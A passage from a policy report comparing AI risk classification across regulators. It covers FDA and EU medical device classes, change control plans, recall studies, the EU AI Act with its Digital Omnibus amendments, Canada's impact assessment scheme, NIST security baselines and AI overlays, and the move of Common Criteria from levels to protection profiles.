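The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that, under the current wording, virtually no medical device software falls into Class I, the class for "everything else". Emergo by UL (2024), a regulatory consultancy, says the rule was meant to mirror the IMDRF matrix closely, and points to a table in EU guidance that matches the two and puts even the lowest IMDRF category in Class IIa.

### One triage tool on four scales

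The tool that moves suspected brain bleeds up the reading list gets a different result on each scale.

| Scale | Result for the triage tool | Position on the scale | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA class | II | Middle of three | The route to market and the controls |
| IMDRF category | III | Second highest of four | Nothing, unless a regulator adopts it |
| IEC 62304 class | C, or lower with credit for outside protection | Highest of three, or lower | How the developer builds and documents the software |
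| EU class under Rule 11 | III on a literal reading, IIb in the guidance table | Highest or second highest of four | How a notified body assesses the device |

The FDA result rests on two facts: the tool makes no diagnosis, and the radiologist reads every scan anyway. The IMDRF result follows from the matrix, because a brain bleed is a critical condition and triage drives clinical management. If the same software differentiated types of stroke so that doctors could choose a treatment at once, it would move to category IV.

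The software's safety class under IEC 62304 depends on whether the ordinary reading list counts as protection outside the software. When the tool misses a bleed, it can also delay the reading of that scan by moving others ahead of it, although a manufacturer could argue that the scan keeps the place it would have had without the tool. Suppose the scan is next in line and the tool flags three scans further back. At ten minutes each, the patient with the bleed waits half an hour longer than without the tool. Class C is the safer choice unless the manufacturer can show that such delays are rare and short.

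Rule 11 is ambiguous even for this one tool. Read literally, the rule suggests Class III, because a late diagnosis of a brain bleed can kill. Under the guidance table, the tool falls in Class IIb because its role is limited.

Some of the disagreement is harmless because a scale for development work and a scale for market access serve different purposes. The difference between the FDA and EU classes is harder to justify. Both sets of classes determine how closely an outsider reviews a product before sale, yet they place the same tool at different levels. Shared medical expertise reduces the disagreement between regulators but doesn't eliminate it.

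### Approving changes in advance

A developer may want to retrain the triage tool every few months, for instance when hospitals buy a new brand of scanner. Manufacturers normally have to file a new submission with the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and each review takes months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the original device.

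FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, updated from a version that the agency finalised in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will get the update.
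3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The manufacturer can then make a covered change without a new marketing application, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, plans are available for all three routes, 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

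Suppose the plan for the triage tool allows retraining for new scanners. After each retraining, the developer must test the tool on 500 new scans that contain bleeds, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. A version that finds 470 bleeds has a detection rate of 94% and a lower limit of 91.9%, so the developer can release it. A version that finds 460 has a rate of 92% but a lower limit of 89.6%, so the developer has to keep the old version in service.

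The FDA has thus approved a range of possible networks without seeing them, based on a test it has reviewed. This is a more practical way to handle retraining than aviation has found so far, since the FAA wants models to stay fixed once they are in service. But it only works for changes that someone can foresee and test. A plan for new scanners wouldn't let the developer add neck fracture detection, because that would change the intended use.

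A plan belongs to a device, so the maker of the hospital fall monitor could have one, but the supplier of its person detector could not get one for the detector alone. If the supplier retrained the shared detector for a carmaker, the monitor's maker would have to run its own protocol before accepting the new version.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of 168 public summaries (16.7%) for devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. They suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. They may be right, but the FDA only published its final guidance in December 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how widely manufacturers will use the plans.

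### How AI devices reached the market

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. The most complete breakdown by route, by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, covers all 1,430 devices authorised from 1995 to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96%) came through 510(k) and 1,094 were radiology devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA authorised 331 devices in 2025.

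Almarie and colleagues studied 168 devices from 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k) and nine through De Novo. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, which gives manufacturers a good reason to find a predicate. Their sample is probably incomplete, because FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 253 authorisations for the same year.

All 168 devices were in Class II. In practice, the three American classes have barely distinguished one AI device from another, and the meaningful distinctions are in the special controls for each type of device. This supports the case for sector expertise, since writing controls for stroke triage takes people who understand stroke triage, but it gives little support to the idea that the level itself should determine how much evidence a system needs. Only 49 of the 168 summaries reported both sensitivity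 (the share of sick patients a device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it correctly clears).

### Recalls and clinical evidence

If a level demands too little evidence, faults should turn up after sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events when each recall of each device was counted separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

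They also used the FDA's public summaries to record whether anyone had validated each device clinically, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for year of clearance, medical specialty and company type, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

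Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. But a large company also has more customers to notice a fault and more staff to organise a recall, so some of the difference may come from how readily companies detect and recall faulty devices. The validation finding is open to similar doubt, because companies that skip trials may differ in other ways from those that run them. The study also relies on public summaries, which may omit trials that manufacturers ran.

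The link with validation looks weaker in a later study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Most of them must also be in the earlier sample.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

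The threefold difference shrinks once the statistical model accounts for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model estimates a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from under 2% to over 12%. Whether a product included hardware predicted recall much better than whether it had a clinical study. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of standalone software.

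Devices with little clinical evidence are therefore probably recalled more often, but nobody has shown that more trials would have prevented the recalls. The two studies found that devices with a prospective trial and devices with no reported clinical validation reached the market under the same framework, mostly by the same route. A buyer who knows only that a tool is an FDA-cleared Class II device can't tell which kind it is.

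### The dispute over equivalence

Critics blame the 510(k) route for this. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that clearance by equivalence lets gaps in evidence pass down a chain of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical validation. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* adds that a new device may perpetuate the flaws of a risky or ineffective predicate, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

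Small losses can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose the first triage tool detects 92% of bleeds, and each successor is compared with the one before it on 300 scans with bleeds. The margin of error on each measured rate is about three percentage points, so a successor that is two points worse may well pass as equivalent. After five such replacements, the tool in use detects only 82% of bleeds.

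A predicate can also be a different kind of device from its successor. Almarie and colleagues found that more than a third of the predicates for 2024 devices did not use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, found larger differences for three devices, including the triage product BriefCase. Their predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

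The FDA answers that it reviews more than equivalence. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency says that the listed devices have met its premarket requirements, including "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which considers whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Special controls support this defence, because every new triage tool must meet the controls for its type, however weak its predicate. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the recall study, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

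The second reply is weak, since Lee and colleagues took their data from the FDA's own public list and recall database. The first is better but answers only part of the criticism. Special controls can ensure that developers run new accuracy tests for each device, but they don't set a minimum score for triage software, so they may not stop a slow decline in accuracy. Good accuracy on stored scans also doesn't prove that patients do better. Critics who want proof of better outcomes are asking for a higher standard than Class II sets, and they would have to explain why a tool that only reorders a list should meet it.

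Lee and colleagues propose a compromise in which some clearances would expire unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data. This suits learned components because their performance in new hospitals is hard to predict before sale.

### Changes to both systems

The EU may be about to move in the other direction. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising its device laws. According to Gleiss Lutz, certificates from notified bodies, which now last five years at most, could become valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews proportionate to risk.

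The proposal also rewrites Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects lower classes for some software, and notes that a device that drops far enough would no longer need assessment by a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in Class IIa or above. The changes could also affect which AI devices count as high-risk under the AI Act, because that status depends on whether a device needs outside assessment.

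The revision isn't law yet, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that the member states reached their own position on 8 December 2026. On the same day, the association of German testing bodies warned in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association would prefer to reduce checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from such checks, but the idea has some merit because it would tie lighter treatment to evidence about the manufacturer.

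In the United States, the unsettled question is how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and often rests on a general-purpose model. No device on the FDA's list used it as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

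The discussion paper suggests grading a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to refine it. It points out that these products range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The IMDRF matrix already separates these two by how their output is used. A chatbot that explains a test result in one message and recommends a dose in the next is harder to place in the matrix, because the significance of its information changes with the question.

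## The case for one law across sectors

Aircraft and medical devices have regulators with decades of experience, but in most countries no authority inspects recruitment software before it goes on sale. Suppose a company sells the same scoring model to an employer to rank job applicants, to a bank to approve loans and to a university to choose students. If each sector kept its own risk tiers, probably only the bank would have a regulator that knows scoring models. Supporters of a single cross-sector law want the same protection for all three groups of applicants.

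Discrimination law already applies to all three, but it mostly works after the harm is done, and a rejected applicant first has to suspect that something went wrong. The European Commission argues in *AI Act*, its public overview of the EU's law, that existing legislation isn't enough because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they can't easily tell whether a hiring tool or a benefits system has treated someone unfairly. This gap is the best argument for a cross-sector law, because sector levels can't fill it where there is no sector regulator.

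Developers could gain too, since a company that sells across sectors would have only one set of rules to learn. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, lists the risks specific to AI as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. All of these can arise in any sector.

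The AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law of this kind. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the case for it is still based on its design.

### Four categories

| Category | Examples | What the law demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025, or December 2026 for nudification apps |
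| High-risk | CV sorting, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | A full set of duties before and after sale | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency only | Customer-service chatbots, image generators | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI, and generators must mark their output | August 2026, with four more months for marking by existing generators |
| Other | Spam filters, most video games | Almost nothing | |

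General-purpose models come under separate rules. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, describes those rules as based on the models' capabilities.

Most AI systems fall into the last category. Developers and users of all AI systems must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus weakened even this duty, and companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act therefore sets almost no baseline, and a system's obligations depend almost entirely on whether it counts as high-risk.

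### Two routes to high risk

Under the amended classification rule in *Article 6* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the way people use it.

The product route has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. In a lift, an AI system that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but one that predicts where the lift should wait only saves people time.

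The Omnibus wrote this distinction into the law. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer count as safety components. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the developer calls it. For example, a system that predicts which floor a lift should wait on would be a safety component if it could move the lift with its doors open.

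The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. According to INNOQ's *Annex III*, the list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, so software isn't high-risk just because it is sold to a school.

A system on the list can escape if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. In recruitment they might work like this:

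- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished, such as the wording of a letter to an applicant.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, for instance that one recruiter marks more harshly than the others, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

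A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. A tool that uses CVs to predict who will perform well is therefore always high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

The developer decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to authorities on request. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus (2025) would have dropped the registration, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a shorter form. Keeping it was sensible, because an authority can hardly check a developer's reasoning about a system it does not know exists.

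### One set of duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole law, contains the current duties. The maker of a high-risk hiring tool would have to do the following:

- **Risk management:** identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the tool's life.
- **Data:** use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases, such as a shortage of older applicants.
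- **Records:** write technical documentation before sale and build the tool so that it logs events automatically.
- **Oversight:** give employers clear instructions, and design the tool so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- **Accuracy:** achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions.

The developer must also have a quality management system, monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

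The AI Act has no graded levels within its high-risk category, so the same list of requirements applies whether a system selects students or controls part of a power grid. Aviation's DO-178C, by contrast, adds objectives at each higher level. Words such as "appropriate" in the Act leave room for judgement, and developers may take the intended use into account, so a sensible assessor would expect better evidence for the power grid. But the Act does not specify how much better. It adjusts some duties, such as documentation, to the size of the company, although small companies can also build very dangerous systems.

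### Who checks

The Act varies who checks an AI system, but not according to the severity of harm. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules, although the official page still shows the text from before the Omnibus.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
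| The other seven areas of Annex III | The developer |
| Products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Notified bodies are outside assessors of the kind that examine medical devices in the EU. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, so a developer who follows them may presume it complies with the law.

These rules can require stricter assessment of systems whose mistakes would probably do less harm. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives software that recognises public figures in media archives as an example of a high-risk system. Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, a notified body must assess it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* also lists software that decides who gets welfare benefits as high-risk, but the developer can do that assessment itself. A wrong refusal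 could leave a family without money for rent, while a mistake in the archive probably means a mislabelled film clip. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, once it has considered how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

The Omnibus clarified when manufacturers can assess high-risk AI in their own products. A lift component can be high-risk only if lift law requires outside assessment, but some product laws let manufacturers do the assessment themselves when they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without such standards or specifications, they have to go to a notified body.

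A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, but when the developer does its own assessment, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan.

### Products with their own laws

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's duties apply directly and become part of the product's existing conformity assessment. For those in Section B, which include aircraft, cars and trains, the duties have to come through the sector's own rules. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. This obligation is one reason for EASA's current rulemaking.

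The Omnibus changed this division. Parliament passed it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July.

| Products | Place in Annex I | How the high-risk duties arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys, lifts, watercraft | Section A, as before | Directly, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits some of them |
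| Machinery | Moved from Section A to Section B | Through new requirements under the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains | Section B, as before | Through sector rules |

KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery change was added late and was contentious for a long time. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

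The wording for aviation is weaker, because rule-makers must take the Act's requirements "into account" but have no explicit duty to reproduce the level of protection. The Omnibus extended this instruction to further parts of aviation law but didn't strengthen it. Two products in Section B could therefore face quite different versions of the same duties.

Medical devices stayed in Section A after a dispute. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), Parliament's position in March would have moved everything in Section A, including medical devices, to Section B. The final law instead lets the Commission limit particular duties where a product's own law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027. Whether a software device is high-risk will still depend largely on its device class,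 and so on Rule 11.

The person detector illustrates how much the result depends on the product.

| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Car's automatic braking | High-risk as a safety component, with duties through vehicle rules |
| Hospital fall monitor | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body |
| Rescue drone | Unclear, because the detector doesn't keep the drone itself safe, but its failure could endanger a survivor |
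| Shop's security camera | No special duties, until someone adds software that identifies people by their faces |

The detector's supplier knows the model, while each customer knows one use of it. The Act addresses part of this problem. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier and the maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. A hospital device company could use this agreement to ask for results from tests in dim rooms, but it would still have to show that its own product complies.

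### Late standards and draft guidelines

The original law would have applied the high-risk duties to listed uses from August 2026 and to products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union cites late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, as reasons.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards. Their draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. A month later the Commission still reported a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, and proposed to start the duties only when standards or other support were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will begin even if the standards aren't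 ready.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are late as well. Article 6 required them, with a comprehensive list of examples, by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that a consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't settle disputed cases, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

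The delay also exempts some systems after it ends. A developer that sells the first unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring tool for many years. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline.

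### Listed uses or measured risk

Critics object that Annex III lists uses without measuring the risk of each system. A tool that ranks applicants for a bakery with ten employees is subject to the same duties as one that filters millions of CVs. The list is also arbitrary in places. It covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, although an unfair car premium could keep someone from driving to work.

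Supporters can reply that a list is predictable because a developer can read it before writing any code, whereas measuring risk requires failure data that a new system doesn't have. The exemption removes some harmless systems, and the Commission can add uses to the eight areas. These are good reasons to use a list to decide which systems need attention, but they don't explain why every system on it should have the same duties.

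Canada's Treasury Board issued a tiered, cross-sector scheme, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in 2019. It applies to systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people. Before using such a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the data, the algorithm and the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum.

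| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one source of expertise | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | At least one source of expertise | A human | The head of the department |
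| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | At least two sources of expertise | A human | The Treasury Board |

Requirements for explaining decisions and training staff also rise with the level. The same questionnaire can lead to different requirements for a tool that schedules appointments and one that decides immigration cases, so a cross-sector scheme doesn't need a single high-risk category.

The score has its own weaknesses. It adds up many answers, so a system with one very serious effect can get a moderate total if its data and algorithm are simple. Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, the tool takes 15% off the impact score. A system at 56% would then move from level III to level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The manufacturer of the motorised warehouse door had to classify it without counting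 the sensor, to avoid this kind of reduction.

Canada's scheme is also easier to run than a law for the whole economy. The same government writes the rules and uses the systems, and it can require departments to publish their assessments. A private developer has more reason than a department to choose answers that keep its score low, and a questionnaire about administrative decisions would help little in assessing a car's brakes.

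### Duplication and bank supervision

Manufacturers complain most about having to prove the same thing under two laws. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomed the machinery change and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. This is an upper limit from an interested party, but even a much smaller cost could reasonably worry a small manufacturer. The association also complained that medical device makers still face overlapping duties, even though the Commission had proposed a fix in December 2025. That proposal is part of the unfinished revision of the device laws.

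The European Union replies that the Act complements product law because it covers risks specific to AI. A device maker can include those risks in its existing risk management and quality system, and the notified body that examines its devices can also assess the AI requirements if it has the necessary competence. This argument is most convincing where device law has no equivalent requirement, for example on bias in training data, and less convincing for general risk management, which device law already requires.

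EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the member states' Council, claims that the power to limit duties "effectively addresses any possible overlaps". That is premature, because whether it does depends on what the Commission adopts by August 2027. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two sets of duties are due around then, which leaves manufacturers a year to use them.

Bank supervisors already examine many of the models that banks use, and the AI Act can cover the same models. Under EU banking rules, a bank that calculates its capital from its own credit ratings must also use those ratings when it decides on loans, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on model risk.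 *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were pleased to get more time for high-risk systems, though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026.

The AI Act addresses much of this by normally making financial supervisors responsible for enforcing it at banks. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, but excluded those that financial institutions provide under their supervisors' oversight. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected, Ireland asked for a definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of laws like Annex I, but the final text adds none.

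Some overlap remains when a bank buys its system. Suppose the developer of a language model builds a credit-scoring product on it and sells the product to a bank. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank's use. If the two disagree about whether the model is accurate enough, one could accept the product while the other stops the bank from using it.

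## The case for a common baseline with sector additions

The AI Act reserves nearly all its requirements for high-risk systems, so the maker of a shop's security camera has to prove almost nothing. Risk levels set by sector don't fill this gap, because shops have no regulator of their own that examines software. A third approach would make every AI system meet a few shared requirements and let each sector add to them.

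Supporters of a common baseline with sector additions want to divide the work by expertise. One body could write the rules that apply in every sector, such as keeping test data out of the training set, but only people who know hospitals can describe the conditions there, such as how dark a ward gets at night.

### Baseline plus

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. One of its chapters, *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels*, describes a "baseline plus" scheme in which all models and applications follow some standard of assurance practice and riskier ones have extra obligations. NTIA concluded that tiers help keep requirements in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities.

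Only one commenter, Guardian Assembly, is credited with the phrase. Many more wanted requirements to rise with risk, including Intel, Adobe, Salesforce and the engineers' association IEEE, but a commenter can want that and still oppose a baseline. SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, asked for audits to focus on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. The software industry association SIIA (2023) told NTIA that systems that threaten legal rights or public safety need more robust measures than spam filters do, and it wanted government to supervise risky systems through sector-based guidance. These groups clearly support the additions, but there is much less evidence that they support the baseline.

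NTIA also wanted a stronger central government role, and in its fact sheet it suggested federal registries of high-risk AI deployments, incidents and audits, as well as oversight of certification where needed. An incident registry is probably the best reason to have a cross-sector body. If the person detector misses hospital patients under blankets, it may also miss flood survivors under tarpaulins, but a medical regulator has no particular reason to tell a drone maker. The UK government proposed a similar role in 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), it planned a central risk assessment function to help existing regulators identify new risks and share good enforcement practice.

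Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed NTIA's approach in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). Omaar argued that US policy should encourage businesses to hire developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. Omaar criticized the whole NTIA report, but a compulsory baseline would affect more companies than anything else in it.

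### Layers in federal computer security

US federal agencies have used a layered scheme for their computer systems for about twenty years. It begins with NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), which rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. The impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system's level is the highest of the three ratings because, as NIST explains, a breach of one of these properties usually ends up affecting the others.

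Each impact level has its own control baseline. The *Baseline coverage heat map* from cyber.trackr.live lists 149 controls even for low-impact systems, which could do only limited harm. It lists 287 for moderate-impact systems and 370 for high-impact ones. A separate privacy baseline of 96 controls is the same at every level.

Agencies have several ways to make the list manageable:

- **Inheritance:** a system can rely on a control that someone else already provides. If a department guards its building, every computer system inside can count the guards.
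- **Compensation:** an agency can replace a control that it can't apply with comparable protection. A small office without enough staff to separate duties might audit more often and screen employees more thoroughly.
- **Downgrading:** if a system is moderate only because of confidentiality, the agency may be able to use the low version of controls that serve availability alone.

It can't remove a control that the law requires.

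Inheritance would suit AI suppliers well. The person detector's developer could document the detector's training data once, and the makers of all four products could use that record. But NIST also expects each system's owner to determine whether an inherited control gives enough protection for that system's risk. Most hospitals, for example, would need more evidence than a record showing that the training data included many daytime street scenes.

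An overlay applies to a group of similar systems and may remove controls as well as add them. NIST gives industrial control systems and cloud services as examples of such groups. It warns that widely different overlays on the same topic may do more harm than good.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing AI overlays for use cases that include generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. In January 2026 it released an outline of the first one, for predictive AI, with forecasting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants as example uses (NIST, 2026). NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay only has to cover what AI changes.

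The outline's summary table lists eleven example controls, and NIST rewrites none of their requirements. For ten of them, it plans only to add guidance on applying the control to AI. For example, it explains how to apply least privilege, the existing rule that users get only the access they need, to models and data pipelines. For the other control, vulnerability scanning, it would also recommend values for settings that organisations normally choose themselves. The table is good evidence that a general baseline can cover AI without being rewritten, at least in computer security. However, the list is unfinished, and NIST asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that its catalogue lacks.

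These overlays protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hiring tool could meet every control and still reject the best applicants, so a full baseline for AI would also need requirements for how well the system performs its task.

Progress has been slow. NIST planned to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. As of its October update, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), lists no draft newer than the January outline. The page also announces the project's new name, adopted because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays also draw on NIST's list of known attacks on machine learning. In November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of that list, which concentrates on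 attacks on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. NIST offers the overlays only as an optional starting point.

### Why Common Criteria moved from levels to profiles

The Common Criteria scheme for IT security products began with general levels and then moved towards requirements for specific product types. For a long time, a vendor seeking one of the scheme's seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) could choose which part of the product the evaluators examined.

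Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* describes how vendors had only a narrow part of a product evaluated to speed up the process, then claimed a high level of assurance without advertising how little it covered. A firewall maker could, for example, leave remote administration out of the evaluation and still sell an "EAL4 firewall" to customers who administer it remotely every day. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* adds that products were very hard to compare because their functional requirements differed. According to Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, cost and delay at the higher levels were another reason for change, because the US authorities wanted more vendors to seek certification to give government buyers more choice. All three companies sell products or advice in this market, but their accounts are consistent.

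The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), began moving away from EALs in October 2009 and stopped accepting evaluations based on them in 2013. It now uses protection profiles, each of which sets out the security functions that one type of product must have and how evaluators should test them. A vendor can therefore no longer leave out an awkward feature that the profile covers. According to NIAP (2023), government agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories write and update these requirements together.

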